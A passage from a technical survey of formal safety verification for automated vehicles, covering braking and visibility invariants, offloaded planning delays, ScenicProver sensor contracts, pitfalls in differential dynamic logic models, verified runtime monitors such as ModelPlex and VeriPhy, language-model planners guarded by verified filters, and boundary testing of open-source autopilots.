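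When a real vehicle comes into view, it is at or beyond the imaginary one's position, so B(v) ≤ F still holds. This reasoning does not cover an oncoming vehicle in the same lane. It also does not cover a child behind a parked van, because the model includes imaginary vehicles only on the roads in its map.

The reasoning also requires that the imaginary vehicle never moves towards the car, so Bozga and Sifakis assume that visibility does not retract. Suppose a car drives at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and can see 100 m. It needs about 92 m to stop, so the invariant holds with 8 m to spare. If fog then cuts the view to 70 m within one decision period, the car can no longer stop within the distance it can see.

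The imaginary vehicle is now 70 m away, and the car still needs 92 m to stop. The step was intrusive, so Lemma 6 fails, and Lemma 7, which depends on it, no longer shows that the next state is safe. Even under full braking, the car would reach the imaginary vehicle at 44 km/h.

Many changes in visibility are harmless. As a car approaches a standing fog bank, the furthest visible point stays fixed on the road, and the car can brake for it as it would for a wall. The assumption fails when that point moves towards the car, for instance because fog thickens around the car or a lorry in the next lane blocks the view round a bend.

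The car in the fog is probably in less danger than the broken invariant suggests, because one period earlier its sensors showed that the road was clear for 100 m. An engineer could store the last point known to be clear in the state and prove the invariant for that point. The proof would then need a guarantee that nothing has entered the hidden stretch since, which is plausible on a motorway between junctions but not in a town. Alternatively, the controller could always allow for the view shrinking to 70 m, which would limit the car to 79 km/h.

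Visibility can also drop while a car is merging. A car at a yield sign pulls out when it can see 90 m of empty main road, and a second later a van blocks all but 50 m of that view. The car still needs three seconds to reach the merging point, so with a 50 km/h limit on the main road, I₂ requires 70 m and no longer holds. This time stopping is not obviously the right response, because the car may already be partly in the way.

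A robot that turns can also leave the area it has seen. Mitsch and colleagues model a robot with a limited angle of vision and prove that it never hits a visible obstacle while driving and never drives into an area it could not observe. Their invariant requires that the robot can stop before its curved path leaves the visible region. With a 60-degree field of vision and a turning radius of 1 m, the path leaves that region after 1.05 m, so a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² must stay below about 1.4 m/s. Under the theorem, a collision with something that runs into the robot from outside its field of vision counts as the other party's fault.

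### Braking on ice

At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. On ice that allows only 1 m/s², it needs 200 m. Full braking keeps the margin F − B(v) constant only if the car slows at the rate used in B.

Suppose the car is on this ice with 45 m free, and its controller still assumes braking of 5 m/s². According to the controller's formula, the invariant holds with 5 m to spare. The controller brakes fully, and half a second later the car has covered 9.9 m and is still moving at 19.5 m/s. The formula gives a stopping distance of 38 m at that speed, but only 35.1 m is left, so the invariant fails after a single step of full braking. The car hits the obstacle at 63 km/h.

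Mitsch and colleagues allow for weak brakes by multiplying every acceleration by an unknown factor between some minimum and 1. The factor may change from one decision to the next, so in the worst case the robot accelerates on good ground and then has to brake on slippery ground. They prove that the robot is safe if the controller calculates with its braking rate multiplied by the minimum factor. With a minimum of 0.2, the car that may accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second needs 231 m instead of 54 m.

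Few drivers would accept a car that keeps such distances in summer. The practical alternative is to estimate the grip and adjust b, but then b can fall while the car is driving. This immediately lengthens B(v), just as a drop in visibility shortens F, and either change can break the invariant in one step.

To avoid this, the car has to know about the ice before it gets there, so that it can treat the ice as a speed limit. If it can see 50 m ahead on the icy stretch, its speed there must be at most 10 m/s. Slowing from 20 to 10 m/s on the dry road takes 30 m, so the car must learn of the ice at least 30 m before reaching it. Bozga and Sifakis's braking function, which depends only on speed, would also have to depend on position.

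In a queue of traffic on ice, the vehicle ahead may be sliding too. For two cars travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road, the RSS formula gives a minimum following distance of 29 m. This assumes that the follower takes half a second to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 5 m/s², while the leader brakes at 8 m/s². If ice cuts both braking rates to a fifth, the distance rises to 106 m. If the follower is on ice but the leader may be on a dry patch, it rises to 206 m.

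### Delay in computing and communication

The car also moves while its software is working. In Bozga and Sifakis's model, the controller acts without delay on the state at the start of each period. Mitsch and colleagues instead use a maximum reaction time that includes sensor, computing and actuator delays. No proof would be possible without some upper limit, because the controller might never run again.

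A controller with a short decision period can still have a long reaction time. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) describes driving software that runs about ten times a second but takes around 0.3 seconds to respond to a new object. The paper studies *offloading*, in which a car sends some of its computing, here trajectory planning, to a nearby server over a wireless link. This saves energy and computing power in the car but adds delay.

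The delay was measured over 500 runs by placing a dummy object in front of a simulated car and timing the car's reaction. In 99% of cases the car reacted within 0.319 seconds when it planned its own trajectory, and within 0.450 seconds when the server planned it. Switching back to the car's own planner took 0.096 seconds, or 0.054 seconds if that planner was already running at a low rate.

To the safe and dangerous situations of RSS, Dehler and colleagues add a *guarded* state, in which the gap is too short for the server's response time but still long enough for the car to switch back and respond by itself. For two cars at 30 m/s, with the acceleration and braking rates of the earlier motorway example, the thresholds are:

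| Gap | State while the server is planning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| At least 55.8 m | Safe | Continue |
| 52.0 to 55.8 m | Guarded | Continue, and start the car's own planner at a low rate |
| Below 52.0 m | Dangerous | Switch back and make the proper response |

At 52.0 m, the car has just enough room for the switch, its response time and braking, so it begins its proper response in time, as the RSS induction requires.

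The rule for starting to offload is too weak as printed. It checks the gap only against the car's own response time, which requires 49.3 m. A car with a gap of 50 m may therefore hand its planning to the server, even though it needs 52.0 m to take it back. Including the switching time in this check would fix the problem.

In eight test drives on public roads, the car entered the guarded state and returned to safe seven times, avoiding an unnecessary switch each time. Six times the guarded state led to a dangerous one, and the car's own planner was already prepared. Four times the situation went directly from safe to dangerous. Dehler and colleagues had added 0.3 seconds to the response times to make critical situations easier to create, so the counts don't measure how often such situations would occur in ordinary driving.

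RSS requires a maximum, but this figure covers only 99% of cases. At ten cycles a second, the car exceeds it about once every ten seconds. Dehler and colleagues consider this acceptable because the next cycle comes 0.1 seconds later and will very likely be on time. Allowing for one late cycle would add about 5 m to the 55.8 m. The longer distance would still not be a bound, since congestion on a wireless network can delay many messages in a row.

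### Sensor contracts in ScenicProver

An engineer who cannot prove that a sensor always works can write a contract specifying the conditions under which it does. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool built on such contracts. The user describes a probability distribution over traffic scenes in the programming language Scenic and writes an assume-guarantee contract for each component. The evidence for a contract can be a proof in the theorem prover Lean 4, a series of simulated runs, or an assumption. From this evidence, the tool calculates a lower bound on the probability that the whole system meets its requirement.

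The main example is an emergency braking system that must keep a car more than 5 m behind the car in front. Both cars drive at up to 5.4 m/s, or about 19 km/h. The system measures the distance with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle reading.

| Component | Contract | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Accurate to 0.1 m if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide | Assumption, based on a manufacturer's guarantee |
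| Laser | Accurate to 0.1 m in weather without rain or snow | Assumption, based on a manufacturer's guarantee |
| Camera | None | None |
| Median filter | Outputs the middle reading | Lean proof |
| Speedometer | Exact | Assumption |
| Safety filter | Brakes fully if the measured distance is at most a set threshold plus 0.1 m | Lean proof |
| Brakes | Full braking takes 0.9 m/s off the speed in each time step, or stops the car | Assumption, with a probability of at least 99% |

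The 0.1 m in the safety filter's contract is again the margin for measurement error. Another Lean proof shows that accurate perception, the safety filter and the brakes together keep the car more than 5 m away.

If the radar and the laser are both accurate to 0.1 m, so is the middle reading, whatever the camera reports. The middle reading either comes from the radar or the laser, or is a camera reading that lies between theirs and is therefore accurate too. Perception therefore meets its contract whenever the car in front is wide enough and the weather is clear, which is true of 35% of the scenes. ScenicProver can count these scenes as successes without simulating them and use all its simulation time on the other 65%.

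Vin and colleagues compare this with what they call testing the system as a whole. That version simulates scenes of every kind and makes no use of the sensor contracts. After eight hours of simulation each, the results were:

| | Whole-system testing | With sensor contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Valid simulated runs | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Runs in which perception broke its contract | 220 | 197 |
| Scenes counted as successes by proof | 0 | 1,876 |
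| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower bound for the whole system | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last row is one percentage point lower than the row above because the brakes may fail in up to 1% of cases. A broken perception contract means the measured distance was off by more than 0.1 m at some moment, which does not necessarily lead to a breach of the 5 m rule. With the contracts, the tool got a better bound in 15 minutes than whole-system testing did in eight hours.

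However, the counts do not agree well. Perception failed in 5.4% of runs in the scenes outside the sensor contracts. If perception never failed in the other 35% of scenes, whole-system testing should have found failures in about 3.5% of its runs, but it found them in 6.1%. Either the simulated sensors sometimes violated their assumed contracts, or the two test series differed in some other way. With a failure rate of 3.5%, whole-system testing would have reached a bound of about 94.4%, almost the same as the bound with contracts.

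A second study gives cleaner evidence for the method. A simulated drone flies along a wall in the wind. It must stay at least 1 m from the wall and the floor, and must move closer to either surface when it is far from it. The drone estimates its position from satellite signals, and also from a camera and motion sensors. The satellite contract assumes good reception, and the camera contract assumes wind of at most 6 m/s. The assumption about how the drone responds to commands sets a further limit on the wind. Under these assumptions, the proofs cover 53% of the scenes.

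No run failed in either version, so the bound depends only on how many scenes count as successes. Whole-system testing completed 1,752 runs in eight hours and reached a bound of 99.61%. The version with contracts completed 1,738 runs, but 3,718 scenes counted in all, and it reached a bound of 99.81%.

People took a long time to write the Lean proofs for the braking system. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes, though the drone is about as complex. ScenicProver generates each theorem from the contracts and Lean checks the proof, so a mistake by the agent cannot get a false theorem accepted. People still have to check that the contracts are the right ones.

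### What a probability gives up

An inductive proof covers every execution, whereas the 94.59% for the braking system is only the probability that a scene drawn at random from one distribution goes well. Up to one scene in 18 may not. The figure no longer applies if the car is sold in a region with more snow than the distribution contains.

The bound also has a confidence level of 99.8%, so if Vin and colleagues repeated the whole series of tests many times, up to two in a thousand series could produce a bound that is too high. The bound applies to the simulated car. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality, and guarantees for runs of unlimited length, to future work.

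Induction made the length of the journey irrelevant, but length matters again when there is a small probability of failure, because the risk accumulates. If the drone succeeds in 99.81% of flights and the flights are independent, it has about a 15% chance of completing a thousand flights without a failure.

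## From the proved model to the running software

A safety theorem in differential dynamic logic (dL) concerns a hybrid program that often fits on a single page. The car runs different software, which is far larger and mostly unverified. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) stresses that such a theorem makes the real system safe only to the extent that the model is adequate. If the model fails to express what its author meant, a faulty controller can pass the proof. Even when the model is right, the software may do something that the model does not allow.

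### A theorem about a car without brakes

Suppose a car drives at a constant 20 m/s and cannot brake. Every half second, its perception software reports the free distance F. The author of the model adds an assumption that looks harmless: no obstacle is ever closer than the 10 m the car covers in one period. The safety claim is

F ≥ 0 → [(F := *; ?(F ≥ 10); t := 0; {F′ = −20, t′ = 1 & t ≤ 0.5})*] F ≥ 0.

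In each cycle, F takes any value of at least 10 m, and the car then drives for up to half a second. It is easy to prove that F never becomes negative, because it shrinks by at most 10 m during that drive.

If a wall stands 25 m ahead, the car is 15 m from it after half a second and 5 m from it after a second. The third report, F = 5 m, fails the test, so dL discards the run. The car hits the wall a quarter of a second later, but no run of the model includes that interval. For a stationary wall, the theorem holds vacuously from the third cycle on, because no runs are left that could make it false. A contradictory assumption, such as F ≥ 50 and F ≤ 40, would discard every run that reaches the test, so the theorem would hold for any controller.

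Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, show that the same mistake can go unnoticed in a realistic model. They reasonably assume that an obstacle never appears closer than the car's stopping distance, since no controller could stop in time if it did. But their controller is faulty because it checks that the car will not reach the obstacle during the coming period and ignores the distance the car needs to stop afterwards.

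In one example, the car stands 1 m from an obstacle and the controller acts once per second. Accelerating at the maximum of 2 m/s² for that second would take the car exactly 1 m, so the controller allows only 1.8 m/s². A second later, the car is 10 cm from where the obstacle was and moving at 1.8 m/s. Braking at 3 m/s², it needs 54 cm to stop. If the obstacle hasn't moved, the model's assumption that the car has room to stop is false, and the proof excludes that run. The only remaining runs are those where the obstacle has jumped at least 44 cm further away, so KeYmaera X proves the controller safe.

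Selvaraj and colleagues call this an *exploiting* controller, because it relies on the environment to compensate for its mistakes. They call a controller *unchallenged* if the assumptions are so strong that it never has to act. In their second model, the nominal controller is assumed never to request an acceleration that would take the car further than its braking distance in one period. This keeps the car safe for that period whatever the safety controller does, so the faulty controller passes verification again. Selvaraj and colleagues do not mention that this assumption also prevents the car from ever moving, because the model starts it at rest, where its braking distance is zero.

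### Two checks on the model

To detect an exploiting controller, the engineer checks that in every state satisfying the invariant, the assumptions permit the obstacle to stay where it is or move away. In these models, this means that the invariant must imply the assumption.

The car without brakes fails this check, because F ≥ 0 does not imply F ≥ 10. The engineer can strengthen the invariant to F ≥ 10, but then the proof fails because the car drives from 15 m to 5 m. The proof for the exploiting controller also fails once the invariant requires room to stop.

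The corrected controller's test also includes the distance needed to stop after the period, as in Model 1 described earlier. With the obstacle 1 m away, the controller would require 1.67 m and keep the car stationary. It passes both the proof and the check only with the stronger invariant. The proof also succeeds in KeYmaera X with the weak invariant, so a successful proof does not show that the invariant is strong enough.

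To detect an unchallenged controller, the engineer deletes the controller from the program and tries to prove the preservation step again. If the step still succeeds, the safety proof does not depend on the controller. The model passes if, without the controller, at least one run breaks the invariant. Trying to prove that the full program has a safe run would expose contradictory assumptions but not an unchallenged controller, because a model with an unchallenged controller has safe runs too.

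Selvaraj and colleagues prove in KeYmaera X that the two checks exclude the two errors. The checks do not exclude other errors, such as assuming a higher braking rate than the real car can achieve.

In *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods*, Selvaraj (2022) also tries to reduce manual modelling, using learning algorithms to build a formal model from existing driving software. A proof of concept applies these algorithms to a module called the Lateral State Manager. A model learned this way should also reproduce the software's faults, so a proof attempt can find them.

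### Monitors derived from a proved model

The second gap, between model and software, can open at any moment of a drive. A programmer may have introduced a bug, or the brakes may be weaker than the model assumes. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, present a method that derives a runtime monitor from a proved model. The monitor compares the values before a step, x, with the values after it, x⁺, and checks whether the model α has at least one run that leads from one to the other:

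⟨α⟩ (x = x⁺).

The safety proof covers every run of the model, so it also covers any step that matches one of them. A car cannot search through runs of a hybrid program while driving, so ModelPlex transforms the condition that a step matches a run into arithmetic on the values before and after the step. It also proves that any step that passes the arithmetic test satisfies the original condition.

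Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, give a small example. A robot in a corridor sets its speed directly. If the distance d to the nearest obstacle is at least εV, it may choose any speed up to V, where ε is the longest time between decisions. Otherwise it must stop. Apart from conditions on the constants, the monitor for the controller is

((d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0) and t⁺ = 0 and d⁺ = d.

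The last two conditions require the controller to have reset its timer and left the distance reading unchanged. Suppose V is 0.5 m/s and ε is 0.2 seconds, so the robot needs 10 cm of clearance to keep driving. If an untrusted controller proposes 0.3 m/s at a distance of 8 cm, the test fails and a fallback controller stops the robot.

A second monitor covers the *plant*, the physical part of the model. For this robot, it checks that the sensed motion is consistent with the maximum speed. The check fails if the distance to the obstacle shrinks by 15 cm in 0.2 seconds. The wheels may be turning too fast, or the obstacle may be coming closer.

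The controller monitor rejects a decision before the robot carries it out, so the robot is still in a state that the proof covers and the fallback is safe. The plant monitor detects a mismatch between the model and the real motion only after it has happened. Braking is then usually sensible, but Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee that it is safe only if there is a limit on how far the real motion deviates from the model. Without such a limit, the monitor detects deviations only when the sensors take a reading, and the fallback is a best effort.

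Sensor readings may be inexact. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors cannot observe their exact state.

A monitor does not repair a faulty model. Selvaraj and colleagues point out that it would detect the exploiting controller's broken assumption too late, when the car was already 10 cm from the obstacle and still moving at 1.8 m/s. With the unchallenged controller, the monitor could make the car brake unnecessarily, because the assumptions exclude ordinary driving.

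### From the monitor to machine code

The monitor's formula is about real numbers, but a processor calculates with numbers of limited precision. *VeriPhy* therefore stores each quantity as an interval that is certain to contain the true value, and accepts a decision only if the test succeeds for every value in the interval. If the interval for the robot's distance runs from 9.99 to 10.01 cm, the 10 cm test is inconclusive and the robot stops.

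*VeriPhy* turns the monitor and the fallback into a program in CakeML, a programming language whose verified compiler produces machine code. The chain of proofs uses three theorem provers. KeYmaera X covers the model and the monitor, Isabelle/HOL covers the step from real numbers to intervals, and HOL4 covers the compilation. Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on commodity robot hardware.

Some parts still have to be trusted:

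- the cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, about 12,000 lines of code, and the translation of definitions between them;
- a hand-written program that reads in the proofs;
- the external solver for real arithmetic;
- the separation in memory between the untrusted controller and the monitor.

The last of these matters most in a car with a large software system, because a bug in the untrusted controller could otherwise overwrite the monitor's data, and the proof would then not apply.

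### Waypoints instead of obstacles

The corridor robot drives straight and changes speed instantly. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) apply the same chain to a vehicle that steers and accelerates. A planner supplies a series of waypoints, each with the curvature of the arc leading to it and a range of arrival speeds.

No vehicle follows an arc exactly, so the model widens the arc into a strip with a tolerance ε on either side. The safety theorem shows that the vehicle stays in the strip and that its speed is within the range whenever the vehicle is within ε of the waypoint. Between waypoints, the vehicle may drive faster as long as it has room to slow down again, so the theorem does not guarantee that it obeys a legal speed limit along the whole stretch.

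The model contains no obstacles, so whether the vehicle can hit something depends on the planner. This is why Bohrer and colleagues write that freedom from collisions reduces to checking the waypoints and speed limits. If the strip is clear while the vehicle drives through it, the vehicle cannot hit anything. Because the model treats the vehicle as a point, the planner also has to allow for its width.

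The proof uses waypoints because proofs about obstacles need restrictive assumptions about how many there are and how they move, and because progress is easier to state when there is a waypoint to reach. In a building with fixed walls, the planner can check the strip once. On a road, another car may enter the strip after the check, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the vehicle will brake for it. The planner would need its own invariant, such as the braking invariant or Bozga and Sifakis's conditions on free space.

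The safety proof required 279 manual interventions and the progress proof required 589. Since the tolerances, delays and acceleration limits are symbols, nobody has to repeat this work for another vehicle that fits the model.

They tested the monitors with a tolerance of 1 m in AirSim, a driving simulator with detailed physics. These are the results for the slowest of three versions of a standard steering controller, and for amateur human drivers on the same courses:

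| Course | Driver | Average speed | Controller monitor failed | Plant monitor failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Controller | 6.3 m/s | 0.1% | 8.2% |
| | Human | 9.9 m/s | 1.1% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns | Controller | 4.0 m/s | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| | Human | 9.7 m/s | 3.6% | 21.1% |
| Wide, fast curves | Controller | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% |
| | Human | 28.9 m/s | 0.3% | 48% |

The car never violated the safety condition, and on the two slow courses it complied with the model most of the time. On the fast course, the plant monitor failed in two thirds of cases, so the proof did not apply to most of that drive. Bohrer and colleagues attribute these failures to tracking error.

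### Autoware under the monitor

Ishii's October 2026 study applies this approach to Autoware. Ishii first writes a detailed model of the path-following controller. Its steering follows Autoware's *pure-pursuit* method, which picks a target point on the path ahead and steers along the arc that leads to it. Another component sets the acceleration from the speed error, but the model doesn't specify how this is calculated.

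Because sines and cosines make the detailed model hard to verify, Ishii proves the theorems for a more abstract model, adapted from the waypoint model of Bohrer and colleagues. It follows a single waypoint over many control steps and permits any curvature and acceleration that satisfy certain conditions. The monitor later checks three of them:

- *Init* holds at the start if the vehicle satisfies the invariant.
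- *Feas* requires the waypoint to lie within the strip around the vehicle's current arc, and the permitted speed range to be wide enough that the vehicle cannot cross it in one step.
- *Go* requires the acceleration to be within its limits, the vehicle not to reverse, and enough distance to remain for the vehicle to reach the permitted speed range before the waypoint.

*Go* resembles the controllability condition for speed limits. Suppose the vehicle drives straight at 10 m/s, should pass the waypoint at no more than 8 m/s, and can brake at 1.5 m/s². Slowing down takes 12 m. With a tolerance of 0.2 m and a step of 0.03 seconds, the vehicle may coast for another step only if the waypoint is at least 12.5 m ahead.

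For the safety theorem, Ishii proves by induction over the control steps that the vehicle stays in the strip and that its speed is in range at the waypoint. The proof uses differential invariants for the motion within each step. The progress theorem covers a vehicle that is moving forward with its waypoint still ahead. The vehicle can accelerate fully if it is too slow or brake fully if it is too fast, and once its speed is in range, it can hold that speed until it arrives. Ishii had to redo both proofs because the originals relied on features that KeYmaera X no longer has.

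A further result is that the abstract model can reproduce everything the detailed model does if the drive starts in a state that satisfies *Init* and every later choice satisfies *Feas* and *Go*. The safety theorem then applies to the detailed model too. The remaining question is how often Autoware meets these conditions.

Ishii modified Autoware to record its target points and had it drive 163 routes, each specified by a start and a goal, on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo. Autoware drove them in two simulators, a lightweight one with simplified vehicle motion and AWSIM, which has a physics engine. Planning or control failed and left no recording in 7 cases in the lightweight simulator and 19 in AWSIM.

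Ishii divided the recordings into overlapping windows, each of which ends when the vehicle reaches the waypoint it was following at the start of the window. There were about 2,700 windows for the lightweight simulator and 2,000 for AWSIM. With tolerances of 0.2 m for position and 0.8 m/s for speed, the results were:

| Outcome | Lightweight simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| *Init* did not hold | 9.4% | 11.2% |
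| Conditions held, waypoint reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Conditions held, waypoint missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Conditions broken, waypoint reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Conditions broken, waypoint missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

For every tolerance Ishii tried, the vehicle reached its waypoint whenever the conditions held. Reaching it meant coming within 0.2 m of the waypoint at a speed within 0.8 m/s of the target. This result applies only to the recorded drives, since the progress theorem does not establish that Autoware chooses suitable accelerations. Ishii also excluded windows that did not cover the whole way to the waypoint, so a vehicle that stopped short would probably not have counted as a miss.

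Ishii estimates Autoware's accuracy by finding the tolerances that best fit its behaviour. In both simulators, with tolerances of 0.2 or 0.4 m for position and 0.8 m/s for speed, the conditions held in more than 98% of the windows in which the vehicle reached its waypoint. With a position tolerance of only 0.05 m, the share of all windows in which the conditions held and the vehicle arrived fell to 63.9% in the lightweight simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM. Ishii concludes that Autoware follows its path to within about 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s (3 km/h) in speed.

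The study establishes that Autoware follows its planned path while the monitored conditions hold, but Ishii leaves collision avoidance to future work. If the planner put a path through a parked lorry, every condition could hold until the vehicle hit it.

The link to the software is also weaker than in *VeriPhy*. Ishii wrote the monitor by hand, and it checked recordings after the drives, so it could not trigger a fallback. According to Ishii, the monitor is fast enough to run during a drive. It would then need a fallback for when a condition fails, which happened in 16% of windows in the lightweight simulator and 23% in AWSIM.

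### A learned planner behind a verified controller

A monitor of this kind can also supervise a neural network or a language model. This arrangement comes from the *Simplex* architecture of the 1990s, which combines an untrusted controller, a simple safety controller and a rule for switching between them. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), Musau, Hamilton and colleagues compare it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, where the student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in.

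The switching rule is hard to design because a car that always uses the safety controller is safe but gains nothing from the better planner. Musau and colleagues tested learned controllers on one-tenth-scale racing cars. Their rule switches to the safety controller if any position the car could reach within a short time overlaps with an obstacle or an opponent's forecast positions. The forecast assumes that the opponent keeps its speed and direction, so the guarantee does not cover an opponent that brakes.

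A guarantee over the whole journey requires the same inductive invariant as the fail-safe plans described at the beginning, that the vehicle always has a verified way to reach a safe state. The system may therefore carry out the planner's proposal only if such a fallback will still be available afterwards. Because the proposal may be late or wrong, the fallback must be ready before the proposal arrives and must not depend on the planner.

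Prebet and colleagues used ModelPlex to derive such a safeguard for a neural network that drives a car. The safety filter in ScenicProver's braking example has the same role.

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) added a verified stop function to a wheeled inspection robot for nuclear sites. The robot navigates with standard, unverified software, and a separate program must stop it immediately when an obstacle is within 5 cm. They verified this program's decisions and its integration with the navigation software, and tested the robot in simulation and in a laboratory. They did not verify the sensor processing or the communication between components.

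The 5 cm rule does not mention speed. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² can stop within 5 cm only if its speed is about 0.3 m/s or less. At higher speeds, the program could meet its specification and the robot would still hit the obstacle. The rule has the same weakness as "the gap to the wall is positive", and a limit on speed or a longer distance would fix it.

*SanDRA*, the planner whose distance rule appeared earlier, uses a large language model as its untrusted component. The model receives a description of the traffic and ranks three combined actions, such as "accelerate" together with "move to the right lane". *SanDRA* translates each action into temporal logic and calculates which states the car could reach while performing it without a collision. If no such states remain at some moment, *SanDRA* rejects the action and tries the next one. If all three fail, or the language model does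 not answer in time, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

In one example, a car approached a junction at 7.7 m/s after its user had asked it to drive faster. The first choice of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was to accelerate into the right lane. The calculation showed that the vehicle ahead would leave the car with no collision-free positions after 2.4 seconds. Changing lanes at constant speed also failed. Slowing down in the same lane would avoid a collision, but the car was going too fast to restore its legal following distance without braking abruptly, which another rule allows only during the car's fail-safe manoeuvre. The system therefore brought the car to a stop.

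In simulated motorway traffic, the researchers compared the system with DiLu, a language-model driver without formal verification. Each system drove 30 times in each of three settings. The table shows how many runs ended without a collision:

| System | Four lanes, lighter traffic | Four lanes, dense traffic | Five lanes, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% |
| *SanDRA*, most likely movements of other cars | 83.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
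| *SanDRA*, all movements the model allows | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both versions of *SanDRA* in the table leave out the formal traffic rules. In lighter traffic, checking actions against a single forecast was no better than not checking them, because the other cars did not always move as predicted. Checking against every movement they were permitted to make prevented every collision. But each run lasted six seconds, so the 100% results together represent nine minutes of driving.

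The simulator often started the car closer to the vehicle ahead than the safe distance. The initial state then violated the invariant, so the base case of the induction failed, and the car had to begin with emergency braking. The simulator also had no emergency manoeuvres, so the fail-safe action in these runs was harder braking instead of a separately calculated trajectory.

Verification took only 0.033 seconds on average in tests on recorded urban traffic, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer and a small model running locally took 0.67 seconds. At 20 m/s, a car travels 111 m while it waits for GPT-4o and 13 m while it waits for the local model. Meanwhile, it relies on a plan that the system has already verified.

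## Tests of existing autopilots and the evidence regulators accept

Engineers can also use the conditions from the proofs to test software that nobody has proved safe. If braking distances and travel times show that a car has a safe course of action, and its autopilot crashes anyway, the autopilot made the wrong choice. Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested four open-source autopilots this way in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024): Apollo, Autoware, and the autopilots of the driving simulators Carla and LGSVL. They consider it virtually impossible to verify a complete autopilot formally because of its complexity and AI components, so they see testing as the only option.

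The study relies on Theorem 1, which Joseph Sifakis co-wrote, to justify testing one vehicle in one configuration at a time. The method therefore has the same gaps as the theorem, including the one for lane changes.

### Three vehicles and a junction

In each test, the ego vehicle starts before a point where its route meets another route. A vehicle with priority approaches that point at the speed limit, and a third vehicle is stopped on the ego vehicle's route beyond that point. The ego vehicle starts with enough room to stop, so waiting is always safe.

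At a merge, going first is also safe if the arriving vehicle is far enough away to satisfy the yield condition and the ego vehicle can stop behind the stationary vehicle from its speed at the merging point. In the earlier example of a car that starts from rest 20 m before a main road with a limit of 50 km/h, the arriving vehicle must be at least 84 m away. The car reaches the merging point at 10 m/s, so the stationary vehicle must be at least 14.7 m beyond that point.

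These exact distances are the hardest case in which the car can still go. Most of the accidents in the 2024 study happened near this boundary, where the autopilot switches from its caution phase to its progress phase and overestimates what the car can do. The study also found traffic violations, software failures and unrealistic assumptions about acceleration and braking.

### Results for eight autopilots

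Li and colleagues' 2025 study added four *end-to-end* autopilots, in which a trained AI model does most of the work from perception to control: InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. The percentages below are the shares of test cases in which the autopilot failed at the switch from caution to progress. Where an autopilot failed regardless of the other vehicles' distances, the table gives the number of combinations of starting position and speed from which it did so.

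| Autopilot | Merge with yield sign | Lane change | Crossing with yield signs | Crossing with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.8% | 29.4% | 55.4% | 27.9% |
| Autoware | 18.0% | No progress, 4 of 4 | 61.2% | 16.7% |
| Carla | 9.0% | 17.5%; no progress, 2 of 4 | 47.5% | No progress, 2 of 4 |
| LGSVL | 31.5% | 10.5% | 58.1% | Unsafe, 4 of 4 |
| InterFuser | 5.1% | 12.5% | 65.5% | 6.7% |
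| MILE | 9.5% | No progress, 2 of 2 | 60.3% | 16.0% |
| Transfuser | 6.8% | No progress, 2 of 2 | 71.5% | No progress, 2 of 2 |
| LMDrive | 2.5% | No progress, 2 of 2 | Unsafe, 2 of 2 | Unsafe, 2 of 2 |

The LMDrive entries for crossings are uncertain. The study's text attributes some of the failures to the car taking the wrong route and reports accidents from only one of the two starts at yield signs.

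Li and colleagues deliberately chose cases near the boundary, which are rare in ordinary traffic, so these percentages are not accident rates. The results show that the autopilots misjudge the travel time that Bozga and Sifakis's policies calculate explicitly. At crossings with yield signs, all seven autopilots with a percentage in the table misjudged it in roughly half of the cases or more.

The 2025 study states a weaker condition for going first than the 2024 study. The ego vehicle only has to reach the meeting point before the arriving vehicle, which reduces the 84 m to 56 m. That is too little for a merge, because the faster arriving vehicle would be right behind the ego vehicle with no room to brake. The difference can affect when waiting counts as overcautious, but it does not excuse the collisions, since the autopilot could have waited.

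### Passing the hard test and failing the easy one

A car that merges safely when the arriving vehicle is 90 m away should also merge safely when that vehicle is 120 m away, because everything it did in the harder case would still be safe. Li and colleagues call an autopilot *rational* if passing a harder test always implies passing the easier ones.

Five of the eight autopilots were not rational. They had accidents or broke rules in cases that were easier than ones they had passed:

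| Autopilot | Scenario | Share of test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Lane change | 3.9% |
| InterFuser | Merge | 1.7% |
| InterFuser | Lane change | 3.8% |
| MILE | Traffic lights | 7.3% |
| Transfuser | Merge | 4.2% |
| LMDrive | Merge | 4.9% |

Apollo was also irrationally cautious in 12.7% of the merging tests, waiting even though all the conditions for going were met. This may partly explain why it failed so rarely at the switch to progress in that scenario. Apollo's merging would have looked almost perfect in a test that counted only collisions.

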